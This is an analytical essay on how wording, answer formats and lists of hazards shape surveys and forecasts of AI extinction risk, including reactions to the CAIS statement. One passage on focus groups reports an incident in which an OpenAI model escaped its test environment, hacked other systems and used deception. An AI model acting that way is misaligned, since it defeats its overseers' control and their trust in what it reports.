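The college graduates' percentages are similar to the experts'. Using odds and examples of rare events changed the graduates' estimate from 2 percent to 1 in 30 million, so it might also change the experts' estimate of 3 percent.

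In the discussion below the announcement, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's forecasters less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but said that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If odds and examples lowered superforecasters' estimates 1,000-fold and experts' 10,000-fold, the medians for extinction from AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. Both groups would look unconcerned, and the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

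Some evidence suggests that answering in percentages didn't keep superforecasters from giving estimates below 1 percent. Their median estimate was 0.0001 percent, or one in a million, for extinction from AI by 2030 and 0.01 percent for extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100. Since they were willing to give numbers this small, they presumably chose 0.38 percent deliberately. That weakens the case against the percentage format for this group, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a list of rare events.

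The background material for the AI question also gave the forecasters seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5 percent, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 percent. One participant suspected that many people treated Ord's estimate of 10 percent, and a similar one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as the most pessimistic position a reasonable person could take. Earlier estimates are better evidence about AI than lightning is, but they may still have drawn the experts toward 5 percent. Both groups had the same list, so it can't by itself explain why the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'.

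Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion during the tournament barely moved either group of forecasters toward the other. This does not show that a new answer format would also leave their estimates unchanged. People notice an argument and can decide to reject it, but they may not notice how a form's layout affects their answers. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

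Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people often treat a very small chance as zero, but give it too much weight once a researcher asks them to think about it. Asking the question can therefore create some of the concern it is meant to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute proposed to test whether top forecasters give consistent answers about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. It was also considering asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the chance of a lightning strike.

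No published test appears to have given experts or superforecasters the ten examples and the "1 in X" format. In November 2025 the panel author who answered Yarrow described the 750,000-fold drop as a measurement problem specific to low probabilities, and said the panel was running tests on framing, with results to follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave that asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population. Asking all three groups the same question makes their answers easier to compare, but by itself it can't show how much each group's answers would change with a different format.

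### Wording in surveys of AI researchers

Random assignment has been more common in surveys of AI researchers. In autumn 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

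| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet researchers who were asked the narrower question gave higher answers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error. A smaller survey in 2022 used the same two wordings and also found medians of 5 percent for the broader question and 10 percent for the narrower one. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit made little difference, although a disaster within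 a century can't be more likely than one at any time.

Every respondent also divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects of human-level AI, including an "extremely bad" one with human extinction as the example. The median for that outcome was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. People may assign less probability to the worst outcome when they must also assign some to the others. The questions also differed in content, so the format may not fully explain the lower mean.

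Wording had a bigger effect on when researchers expected AI to outperform people. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Before answering the occupations question, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last that machines could take over. Grace and colleagues suggest that considering these examples may have led to later dates, though the two questions also differed in other ways.

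Asking for a date instead of a probability also changed the answers. Some researchers gave the year by which they expected a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at all tasks, and their answers came to 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. This randomised comparison shows that question format can affect experts' answers about AI. However, it concerns the timing of a technology rather than extinction, and the twofold difference is far smaller than the drop in the public survey.

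AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace wrote in October 2025, responds to the suggestion that researchers who say 5 percent mean something far smaller. It argues that a person who believed 0.0001 percent and felt obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. Grace knew of only one case of the effect in the public survey, and doubted that answers given after a list of rare events would be more reliable.

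The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks, because Titotal's argument doesn't require people to start with 0.0001 percent and round it. They may start with only a feeling that extinction is very unlikely and choose a percentage that sounds low enough. The high answers are a better reply to the argument. A researcher who writes 30 percent can hardly mean "extremely unlikely but not impossible", and enough researchers gave high answers to bring the mean to at least 14 percent on all three extinction questions.

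Grace also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time will encounter many rare events to compare it with, so their estimates should fall if such comparisons have a lasting effect. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, but some of them may have thought about it so much because they were worried. Researchers who had given the subject little or very little thought had the same median of 5 percent, so the headline figure wasn't due to those whose worry had drawn them to the subject.

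AI Impacts describes the extinction result as robust across versions of the question, and the median has been 5 or 10 percent in every wave it has reported since 2016. Results from a 2024 wave were not yet available when Grace wrote. But all the answers behind those medians were percentages. They show that researchers give similar percentages when the wording changes, but not whether the same researchers would give equivalent estimates in the form "1 in X".

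## When naming another disaster raises concern about AI and when it lowers it

The CAIS statement contains no percentages or odds, so any effect it has on people's judgment of AI must come from its wording, its signatories or the two disasters it names. Mentioning nuclear war could make AI seem more dangerous by association or less dangerous by comparison. A pollster could test this by showing one random group the full statement and another a version that stops at "global priority". Nobody appears to have published that experiment, or any other that randomly adds or removes nuclear war, pandemics or climate change alongside AI. For now, predictions have to rely on related experiments and on the reasons people give for rejecting the statement.

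### The closest experiments on AI

In the largest relevant study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

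The same experiments came close to testing for contrast. Critics say warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI already causes, and someone who has just read about the end of humanity might well find biased software trivial. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten than the control group did, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, those who read the headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. So reading about a greater danger didn't reliably make a lesser one seem smaller. But both dangers came from AI, and the control group read nothing, so these results can't show what the words "nuclear war" add to a warning.

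In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) randomly assigned 111 AI experts to one of four readings. One was an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about the dangers of technologies other than AI. The readings also differed in author, tone and argument, and each went to fewer than 30 people on average, so the study couldn't isolate the effect of discussing other technologies either.

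An older American survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) varied which hazards people rated alongside AI, as a side effect of its design. According to the questionnaire in *Appendix B*, each person rated five randomly drawn global risks, one at a time, so some people rated weapons of mass destruction before AI and others didn't. Comparing the two groups' ratings of AI would be a fair but weak test. *Appendix C* lists 15 risks and 573 ratings of AI. If every risk was equally likely to come up, in any order, about one in seven of the people who rated AI saw weapons of mass destruction first, which is roughly 80 people and too few to detect a small shift.

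### Does AI belong with the other disasters?

Norbert Schwarz, who ran the television study, and Herbert Bless proposed that the direction of a shift depends on how people categorise the example. The judgment moves toward the example if they include it in their picture of the thing they are judging, and away from it if they leave it out and use it as a standard.

One experiment tested this with Richard von Weizsäcker, a popular German president who belonged to the Christian Democratic party but stood apart from party politics while in office. Before rating the party on an 11-point scale, some people answered a question about which party he belonged to, and others answered one about the office he held. People who had answered neither question gave the party 5.2. Thinking of Weizsäcker as a party member raised the rating to 6.5, while thinking of him as president lowered it to 3.4 by making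 the party look worse in comparison.

Nuclear war isn't part of AI in the way that Weizsäcker was part of his party, so a closer parallel to the CAIS statement is another study by Schwarz and Bless. In that study, thinking about politicians caught in a scandal lowered Germans' trust in politicians generally but raised their trust in particular politicians who weren't involved. By the same logic, a reminder of nuclear war should raise concern about global dangers as a whole but lower the rating of AI by itself. The CAIS statement speaks of "other" societal-scale risks, which seems to invite people to count AI among them. That wording may weaken the contrast for readers who accept that AI is such a risk.

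Some readers have a reason not to group AI with disasters such as nuclear war. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that nuclear war never felt abstract the way AI takeover does, because nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities and every schoolchild has seen the pictures. If people think of "societal-scale risks" as dangers that have already killed on a large scale, they will leave AI out of that group and judge it against the dangers in it.

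### Looking for similarities or differences

Thomas Mussweiler extended the selective-retrieval explanation of anchoring to cover judgments that move either toward or away from the standard of comparison. When people compare two things, they form a quick impression of whether the two are alike and then look for evidence that fits it. If they look for similarities, they find them and their judgment moves toward the standard, whereas looking for differences moves it away.

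In an experiment published in 2001, Mussweiler had students compare two pictures, asking some to look for similarities and others for differences. The students then read about someone who had adjusted to university well or badly, and described their own adjustment. Those who had looked for similarities described themselves as doing better after reading about the successful student than after reading about the struggling one, while those who had looked for differences showed the opposite pattern. The pictures had nothing to do with university, so the habit of looking for similarities or differences had carried over.

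This suggests that the text around a comparison affects how readers judge AI. An article that describes arms races and false alarms before naming nuclear war should encourage readers to look for similarities, and so raise their concern about AI. If the article names nuclear war without explanation, readers rely on their first impression, which for many may be that a chatbot is nothing like a missile. Mussweiler and two colleagues later found that when people judged themselves, their judgments tended to move toward a moderate standard (assimilation) and away from an extreme one (contrast). If that holds for hazards, someone who wants AI to seem serious may be less likely to get the opposite effect by comparing it to a pandemic than to nuclear war, because most readers have lived through a pandemic and may find it less extreme.

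### Judging dangers together or alone

The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that people weigh features differently when they judge two options side by side (joint evaluation) and when they see only one (separate evaluation). In a 1996 study, people said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
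| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. People could make use of the number of entries only when they had another dictionary to compare it with.

The severity and probability of an AI catastrophe are hard to judge in isolation. A reader who compares it with nuclear war might notice that even a large nuclear war would probably leave survivors, while extinction would not, which would make AI seem worse. The reader might also think of the thousands of warheads that already exist, which would make an AI catastrophe seem less likely by comparison. Hsee's account therefore predicts that a comparison could raise AI's perceived severity and lower its perceived probability at once. The effect on AI's priority would depend on whether the reader cared more about severity or probability.

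Some research on AI messages has people compare messages side by side, known as joint evaluation, without testing how this affects their answers. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which were most and least likely to make them act. Existential risk scored lowest of the six themes, and weapons of mass destruction scored modestly well. But people judged the existential risk messages against others about jobs and children, and a message that ranks low in such a comparison can still worry people who see it alone.

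### How likely a danger feels

Paul Windschitl's experiments distinguish the chance people would calculate from how likely something feels. In an experiment he ran with Gary Wells, people imagined holding 21 of the 88 tickets in a raffle. In one version, the five other players held 12 to 15 tickets each. In the other, one rival held 52 and the rest held six or fewer each. The chance of winning was 24 percent in both versions, but people felt more likely to win when no rival held a large share.

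Windschitl and other colleagues found a similar effect with illness. People who were told how common a disease was among women thought women less vulnerable to it if they were also told that men had a higher rate, even though the figure for women was the same. If this applies to AI, naming a more probable disaster should make AI feel less threatening without changing people's percentage estimates much.

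Superforecasters and the public seem to disagree about whether AI is more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, so comparing the two could make AI feel more dangerous to superforecasters and less dangerous to the public. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters judged AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. In a YouGov poll, AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction, behind both nuclear weapons and pandemics.

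Familiarity may matter too. In the Irish survey by Timmons and colleagues, naming the unfamiliar hazard raised concern only about that hazard, while naming the familiar one was associated with lower ratings of the others. AI is the less familiar danger in the CAIS statement, so naming it first may draw attention to it, but the mention of nuclear war may then divert some of that attention.

None of these theories was tested on AI catastrophe. Together they suggest that contrast is somewhat more likely than assimilation when people rate AI on its own immediately after a brief mention of nuclear war with no explanation. Assimilation is more plausible when the message explains what the two dangers have in common.

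### Why people reject the CAIS statement

The best direct evidence on how people react to the comparison is Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, published in August 2023. In an earlier survey, the organisation had estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. It then recruited 1,101 different Americans online, asked whether they agreed, and had them briefly explain their answers. Of these, 342 disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations into themes, and a second checked the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes.

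| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Approximate share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 7% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 3% |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5% | 2% |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 1% |

Many of the people who cited other priorities objected to the comparison itself. One thought it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war". Another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". A third called AI's risks worth considering, "but not to that extreme".

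Among people below the median age of 30, 43.3 percent said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8 percent of older people. Rethink Priorities suggests this may be because many of these replies mentioned climate change or other causes associated with the political left. Older people were somewhat more likely to reject the idea of extinction, at 28.4 percent compared with 19.1 percent. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the difference on extinction only just reached statistical significance.

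The study also reports that "other priorities" and "not yet" appeared together in 7.9 percent of replies, more often than any other pair. This is weak evidence of a single underlying objection, that other dangers are more urgent, because the two reasons would appear together in about 7.8 percent of replies (36 percent of 21.6 percent) even if they were unrelated. Most people gave only one reason, so the overlap may mean a little more than this comparison suggests. "Not extinction" and "not yet" appeared together in just 1.5 percent of replies, when chance alone would give about 5 percent.

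An actual AI incident might answer the "not yet" objection better than a comparison with another disaster. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people recorded their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. In July, a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic fairly well convinced liberals, but not conservatives, that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about. In August, the firm replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious reports that people stopped treating future risks as implausible.

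Engagious didn't assign the scripts at random, and it changed other arguments between rounds, so the incident may not fully explain the result. The new script also acknowledged that the risks sounded like Hollywood, and people responded by mentioning *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Still, the result fits the idea that many people want evidence from AI itself before they will group it with disasters that have already happened.

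### What the objections say about the comparison

The Rethink Priorities study raises the possibility that the comparison with nuclear war puts people off, but doesn't claim to have shown it. There are several reasons to be cautious about that conclusion.

Someone can object to ranking AI with nuclear war and still be very worried about AI. Suppose someone rates their concern about nuclear war at 9 out of 10 and about AI at 7. If they take "alongside" in the CAIS statement to mean "equal to", they will disagree with the statement, even though 7 is a high score. The comparison may even have raised that score. They might have rated AI at 5 on its own, then moved up to 7 after thinking about nuclear war, while still objecting that AI isn't a 9. This would be assimilation, but their written explanation would look like a complaint about the comparison.

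Other evidence suggests that people like this exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into steps, includes one speaker who finds AI's potential frightening, especially in war, but rejects the nuclear analogy because it implies a fatalistic outlook. In a separate survey, Rethink Priorities found that only 13 percent of people gave AI no chance of causing extinction. That is half the share who disagreed with the CAIS statement, so if the samples were comparable, at least half of those who disagreed thought extinction was possible, though some may have thought it barely possible.

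People's explanations of what influenced them may also be wrong. In a 1977 study, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best quality. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12 percent the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Similarly, a person who dislikes alarming predictions about technology may disagree with the CAIS statement immediately, then look for a reason and pick the comparison to nuclear war because they have just read it. If the statement hadn't mentioned nuclear war, the same person might have disagreed just as firmly and written that the government has more important things to do.

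The study was also more likely to detect ways that mentioning nuclear war lowered agreement than ways it raised it, because the researchers formally analysed only the replies of people who disagreed. If the mention had persuaded other people to agree, by making clear that the danger was mass death and not job losses, the table of objections couldn't show it. The replies of those who agreed might not have revealed much either, since many simply repeated that AI was risky.

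The figures give a rough idea of how much support the comparison could have lost. About 11 percent of everyone asked said that other priorities mattered more. If all of them would have agreed with a sentence that named no other disaster, agreement would have been 11 percentage points higher. The true loss is probably much smaller, since many of them named problems that the statement doesn't mention and would presumably still have thought those more important. A few people who gave other reasons also complained about the comparison, but probably too few to change this estimate much. The comparison also persuaded an unknown number of people, so its net effect could be a loss, a gain or nothing. Only testing the sentence without the comparison could show which.

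### The argument over leaving out climate change

Climate change came up often among people who thought other priorities mattered more, although the CAIS statement doesn't mention it. In the discussion below the study, one reader argued that this omission was probably the statement's biggest mistake. The reader thought people on the left might suspect that a list of global dangers without climate change had a right-wing slant, or that its signatories wanted to distract from it. The reader proposed including climate change in a broader list of risks "to our species or our civilization".

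Another reader expected that adding climate change would lose the statement support from some people on the right, who would dislike any mention of it, and from some on the left, who would think that listing AI beside it trivialized it. The first reader replied that leaving it out was also a political signal, so no version could be neutral. That reader also argued that evidence about AI was unlikely to persuade people who deny climate change either, so the statement should have tried to win over those who accept that it is happening.

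They also disagreed about whether climate change belongs on the list. Climate economists mostly argue over whether warming will cost some percentage points of global income, which would be terrible but far from the collapse of civilisation. The sceptical reader pointed out that world income per person in 2000 was about half what it is now, and most countries had not collapsed then. The reader who wanted to include climate change replied that warming, unlike the other dangers, is certain to happen, and that its worst outcomes could include food shortages or war between nuclear powers. The sceptical reader still thought the CAIS phrase "societal-scale risks" was broad enough to include it.

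The survey supports the claim that some people had climate change in mind, but it is weaker evidence that mentioning climate change would have won them over. Someone who wrote that a changing climate would wipe out humanity long before AI could is ranking the two dangers, and might object just as strongly to a sentence that put AI "alongside" climate change. The omission matters more for people who would accept AI as a priority but distrust a list that leaves out their main concern, and the study didn't count those people separately.

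Theories of comparison don't settle the argument either. Climate change is gradual and most people expect to live through it, so it is a less extreme standard than nuclear war and might produce less contrast. But if it leads readers to think of slow damage instead of sudden mass death, AI extinction may seem even more out of place beside it. Political loyalty could outweigh both effects. One participant in the discussion noted that nobody knew the effect's size or even its direction, although a survey experiment could measure it cheaply.

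### The same sentence in later surveys

Pollsters have kept using the CAIS wording, usually unchanged. This makes surveys easier to compare over time, but each new survey repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Identical wording can still produce different results. Rethink Priorities' figure of 59 percent was 11 points below that of the July 2023 poll of American voters.

The most recent example comes from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience for another 48. Soares and Kestin surveyed people before and after, and 89 of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that agreement with the CAIS statement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong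 agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

These people had chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, so their support is weak evidence of what the public thinks. Because 93 percent already agreed, the overall figure had little room to rise. Strong agreement is a better measure of the change, but people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey.

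The same survey shows that people can accept the comparison with nuclear war without thinking an AI catastrophe likely. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 57 percent put this at 40 percent or more. Since 93 percent agreed with the CAIS statement, at least 36 percent must have agreed while giving a probability below 40 percent.

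After the talk, 29 people gave a higher probability and six gave a lower one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Increases were most common among the 15 people who had heard little about the subject before, nine of whom raised their estimates while none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though the group is too small to establish a trend.

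The talk probably explains most of the overall rise, but the CAIS statement on the survey form may also have contributed. People gave their first probability before reading the statement, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave their second after reading it and spending an hour hearing about extinction. No group skipped the statement, so the survey can't separate its effect from the talk's.

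## How the list of hazards changes the ranking of AI

Someone who agrees that AI belongs alongside nuclear war may still fear one far more than the other. Pollsters have tried to measure this difference by asking about several causes of extinction in the same survey. AI usually ranks well below nuclear war, but the size of the gap depends on how they ask.

YouGov (2023) asked British adults in mid-2023 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Rethink Priorities had asked Americans that April to pick only one. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to write down three causes without showing them a list. In another American poll, YouGov asked people to rate nine causes separately.

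| Poll | Who answered | What they did | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Picked one cause | 4% | 42% | – | 8% |
| YouGov, mid-2023 | British adults | Picked up to three | 17% | 55% | 38% | 29% |
| Elsey and Moss, summer 2024 | 1,452 British adults | Wrote down three, with no list | 9% | 42% | 58% | 37% |
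| YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US citizens | Rated how likely each was | 44% | 70% | – | – |

The 44 percent in the last row combines the 17 percent who called extinction from AI very likely and the 27 percent who called it somewhat likely. People chose nuclear war about ten times as often as AI when they could pick only one cause, and about three times as often when they could pick up to three. In the separate ratings, the ratio was only 1.6 to one.

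The polls differ in more than format. Two were British and two American, they took place up to 16 months apart, and only Elsey and Moss set a time limit, of 100 years. News can also change the ranking even when the question stays the same. In January 2022, 43 percent of 1,747 British adults told YouGov (2022) that nuclear war was among the likeliest causes of extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, the figure rose to 61 percent.

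### How many causes people can choose

Suppose everyone in a country thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction, climate change the second most likely and AI the third. AI will get 0 percent in a poll that lets each person pick one cause and 100 percent in a poll where each person picks three, although nobody has changed their mind.

The Rethink Priorities poll shows a milder version of this. Twenty-two percent of people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, but only 4 percent picked it as the most likely cause. The same people answered both questions, so differences in country or date can't explain the gap. Most of the 22 percent must have thought something else was more likely.

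YouGov's British survey allows a similar comparison. Only 17 percent chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 64 percent said the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. For nuclear war, the figures were 55 and 88 percent. This comparison is less direct because a person may want a plan for something unlikely. For example, 62 percent wanted one for meteorites.

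A limit on choices also means that one answer can take the place of another. Elsey and Moss found that voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to mention AI. This surprised them because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about AI. They suggest that these voters may have had room to name a less obvious risk, since they were much less likely than others to write down climate change.

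American polls show the same pattern. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6 percent of Republicans and 3 percent of Democrats would pick AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an August 2025 poll of 1,128 US citizens, who could choose up to three causes. Only 12 percent of Republicans chose climate change, compared with 56 percent of Democrats, while 18 percent of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats chose AI. Republicans may worry more about AI, but a question that limits how many causes people can choose can't show that.

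Separate ratings avoid this problem and may also depend less on which other hazards are on the list. Earlier in April 2023, YouGov had asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, without listing other causes, and 46 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When YouGov put AI in the list of nine, the figure was again 46 percent. However, YouGov had also moved a question mentioning "profound risks" from AI so that it came later in the survey. That change might have lowered concern while the list raised it by about as much.

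The ranking still depends on whether people rate concern or likelihood. In the poll of nine causes, AI ranked fifth by concern but seventh by likelihood. An act of God ranked third by likelihood, at 62 percent, but only 42 percent of people were concerned about one, fewer than were concerned about AI. Presumably, some people who expect God to end the world aren't worried about it.

### Asking without a list

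Elsey and Moss asked British adults an open question, which let them answer in their own words, and about 9 percent named AI. A year earlier, 17 percent had chosen AI from YouGov's list. More people named climate change in the open question (58 percent) than chose it from the list (38 percent).

Nearly everyone who answered the open question gave three causes, while people shown YouGov's list seem to have chosen about two, so it is fairer to compare each hazard's share of all the answers. Climate change received about 19 percent of answers in both surveys, but AI received about 3 percent in the open question and 8 or 9 percent on YouGov's list, where people saw it named.

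Elsey and Moss offer two possible explanations for why AI might be chosen from a list of causes of extinction but not named unprompted. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, and then find it plausible. In that case, closed questions partly create the concern they measure. Or people may think of it but worry about looking silly until they see it on a list, which shows them that it is an acceptable answer. Open questions would then understate a concern that people already have.

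Categories affect the ranking even when a survey asks open-ended questions, because someone has to sort the answers afterwards. Elsey and Moss counted climate change separately from pollution and other environmental problems, and nuclear weapons separately from war in general. Climate change then came first. When they regrouped the same answers into broader categories, war and weapons of mass destruction came first with 75 percent and environmental problems second with 65 percent.

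The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, has asked Americans a similar open question since 2022. Each survey recruited about 300 people online. The share who named AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of extinction rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in a 2026 survey. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't think the 34 percent means much by itself, but the rise is too large and steady to be only sampling error.

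By late 2025, Americans no longer seemed to need a list to think of AI. AI made up about 8 percent of all answers both in the Observatory's survey, which gave no list, and in YouGov's August survey, which did. A larger share of respondents named AI in the Observatory's survey (24 percent, compared with 16 percent in YouGov's), but the Observatory asked for three answers, while YouGov's respondents gave only about two. Because the two samples came from different sources, this comparison can't show that the format no longer matters.

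Open-ended survey questions can make experts look unconcerned too. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" The centre concluded that existential threats were not the researchers' main concern. But a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance, as many did in the survey by Grace and colleagues, and still worry most about something much more likely, such as misinformation.

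### Why naming a danger makes it seem more likely

In 1994 Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which says that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event it describes. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A will happen rather than B is:

support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

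A broad description such as "natural causes" may not bring every example to mind. Splitting it into parts, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of causes they had overlooked and makes each part more prominent. The parts therefore tend to have more total support than the broad description.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about a randomly chosen death in the United States. Some students estimated the chance that it was due to natural causes, and their average answer was 58 percent. Others judged three kinds of natural cause separately, and gave 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes. These add up to 73 percent, although the three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes."

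Suppose a person's support for "an AI catastrophe" is 2 and their support for "no AI catastrophe" is 8, which gives a probability of 20 percent. A questionnaire then splits the catastrophe into an AI-designed pandemic, a war started by AI and a takeover by AI. If each has a support of 1, the total rises to 3 and the probability rises to 3 ÷ 11, or about 27 percent, even though the person has learned nothing new about AI.

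A 2023 YouGov poll found something similar. Before mentioning any causes, it asked Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. But 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it, and 66 percent about nuclear weapons ending it. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also worry about the human race ending. YouGov calls this inconsistency an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. The poll isn't a clean test of support theory, because concern isn't a probability and everyone answered the general question first. Still, the 23-point gap between concern about nuclear weapons and general concern is hard to attribute to chance.

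A danger that isn't on the list may lose most of its support. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people why a car might fail to start. People given a full list of causes put about 8 percent of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a list with several major causes removed. Their "other" category should have risen to about 47 percent, but they put only 14 percent there. If a pollster left AI off a list of possible causes of extinction, some people who would have chosen AI would probably not choose "other" instead.

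Unpacking a category into examples can lower estimates of its likelihood as well as raise them. In 2004 Steven Sloman and colleagues found that unusual examples could make a category seem less likely. People gave a lower chance of death from disease when the description mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis than when it just said "disease". This may matter for AI catastrophe because many people find the scenarios strange. A list that includes microscopic robots and rogue factories might lower their estimates, while one that includes cyberattacks and engineered viruses might raise them. The experiment wasn't about AI, so this is only a prediction.

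### Equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different explanation in 2005. They argued that people asked to assign probabilities to the items on a list start by giving each an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. Their answers therefore depend on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

In one experiment, business students estimated the probability that the Jakarta stock index would close within each range on a list. Some lists divided the lower values into several ranges and put the higher values into one, while others divided the higher values more finely. Students tended to put more total probability on whichever part their list divided into more ranges. In other experiments, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

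A simple formula captures the idea. If a list has k items and a person's belief about one of them is p, then:

judged share = w(1/k) + (1 − w)p

Here w is how much weight the person gives to equal shares. Suppose someone believes that AI accounts for 5 percent of the total risk of extinction, and w is 0.5. On a list of four hazards, the judged share is half of 25 percent plus half of 5 percent, or 15 percent. On a list of ten, it is half of 10 percent plus half of 5 percent, or 7.5 percent. The next table adds nuclear war, on the assumption that the same person believes it accounts for half the risk:

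| Hazard | Belief | Judged share, list of four | Judged share, list of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Nuclear war | 50% | 37.5% | 30% |

The person believes nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction, but in their answers it is only 2.5 times as likely with the short list and four times as likely with the long one. AI ranks below nuclear war on both lists. If each hazard has one entry and people give equal shares the same weight throughout, partition dependence narrows the gaps between hazards without changing their order.

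The order can change if one hazard has several entries. Suppose a list of ten includes three kinds of AI catastrophe. Each AI entry gets 5 percent from equal shares, and the person's belief that AI accounts for 5 percent of the risk adds another 2.5 percent, so AI's total is 17.5 percent. A hazard with one entry that the person believes accounts for 20 percent of the risk gets 15 percent. AI appears to be the greater danger, though the person thinks it is only a quarter as likely to cause extinction.

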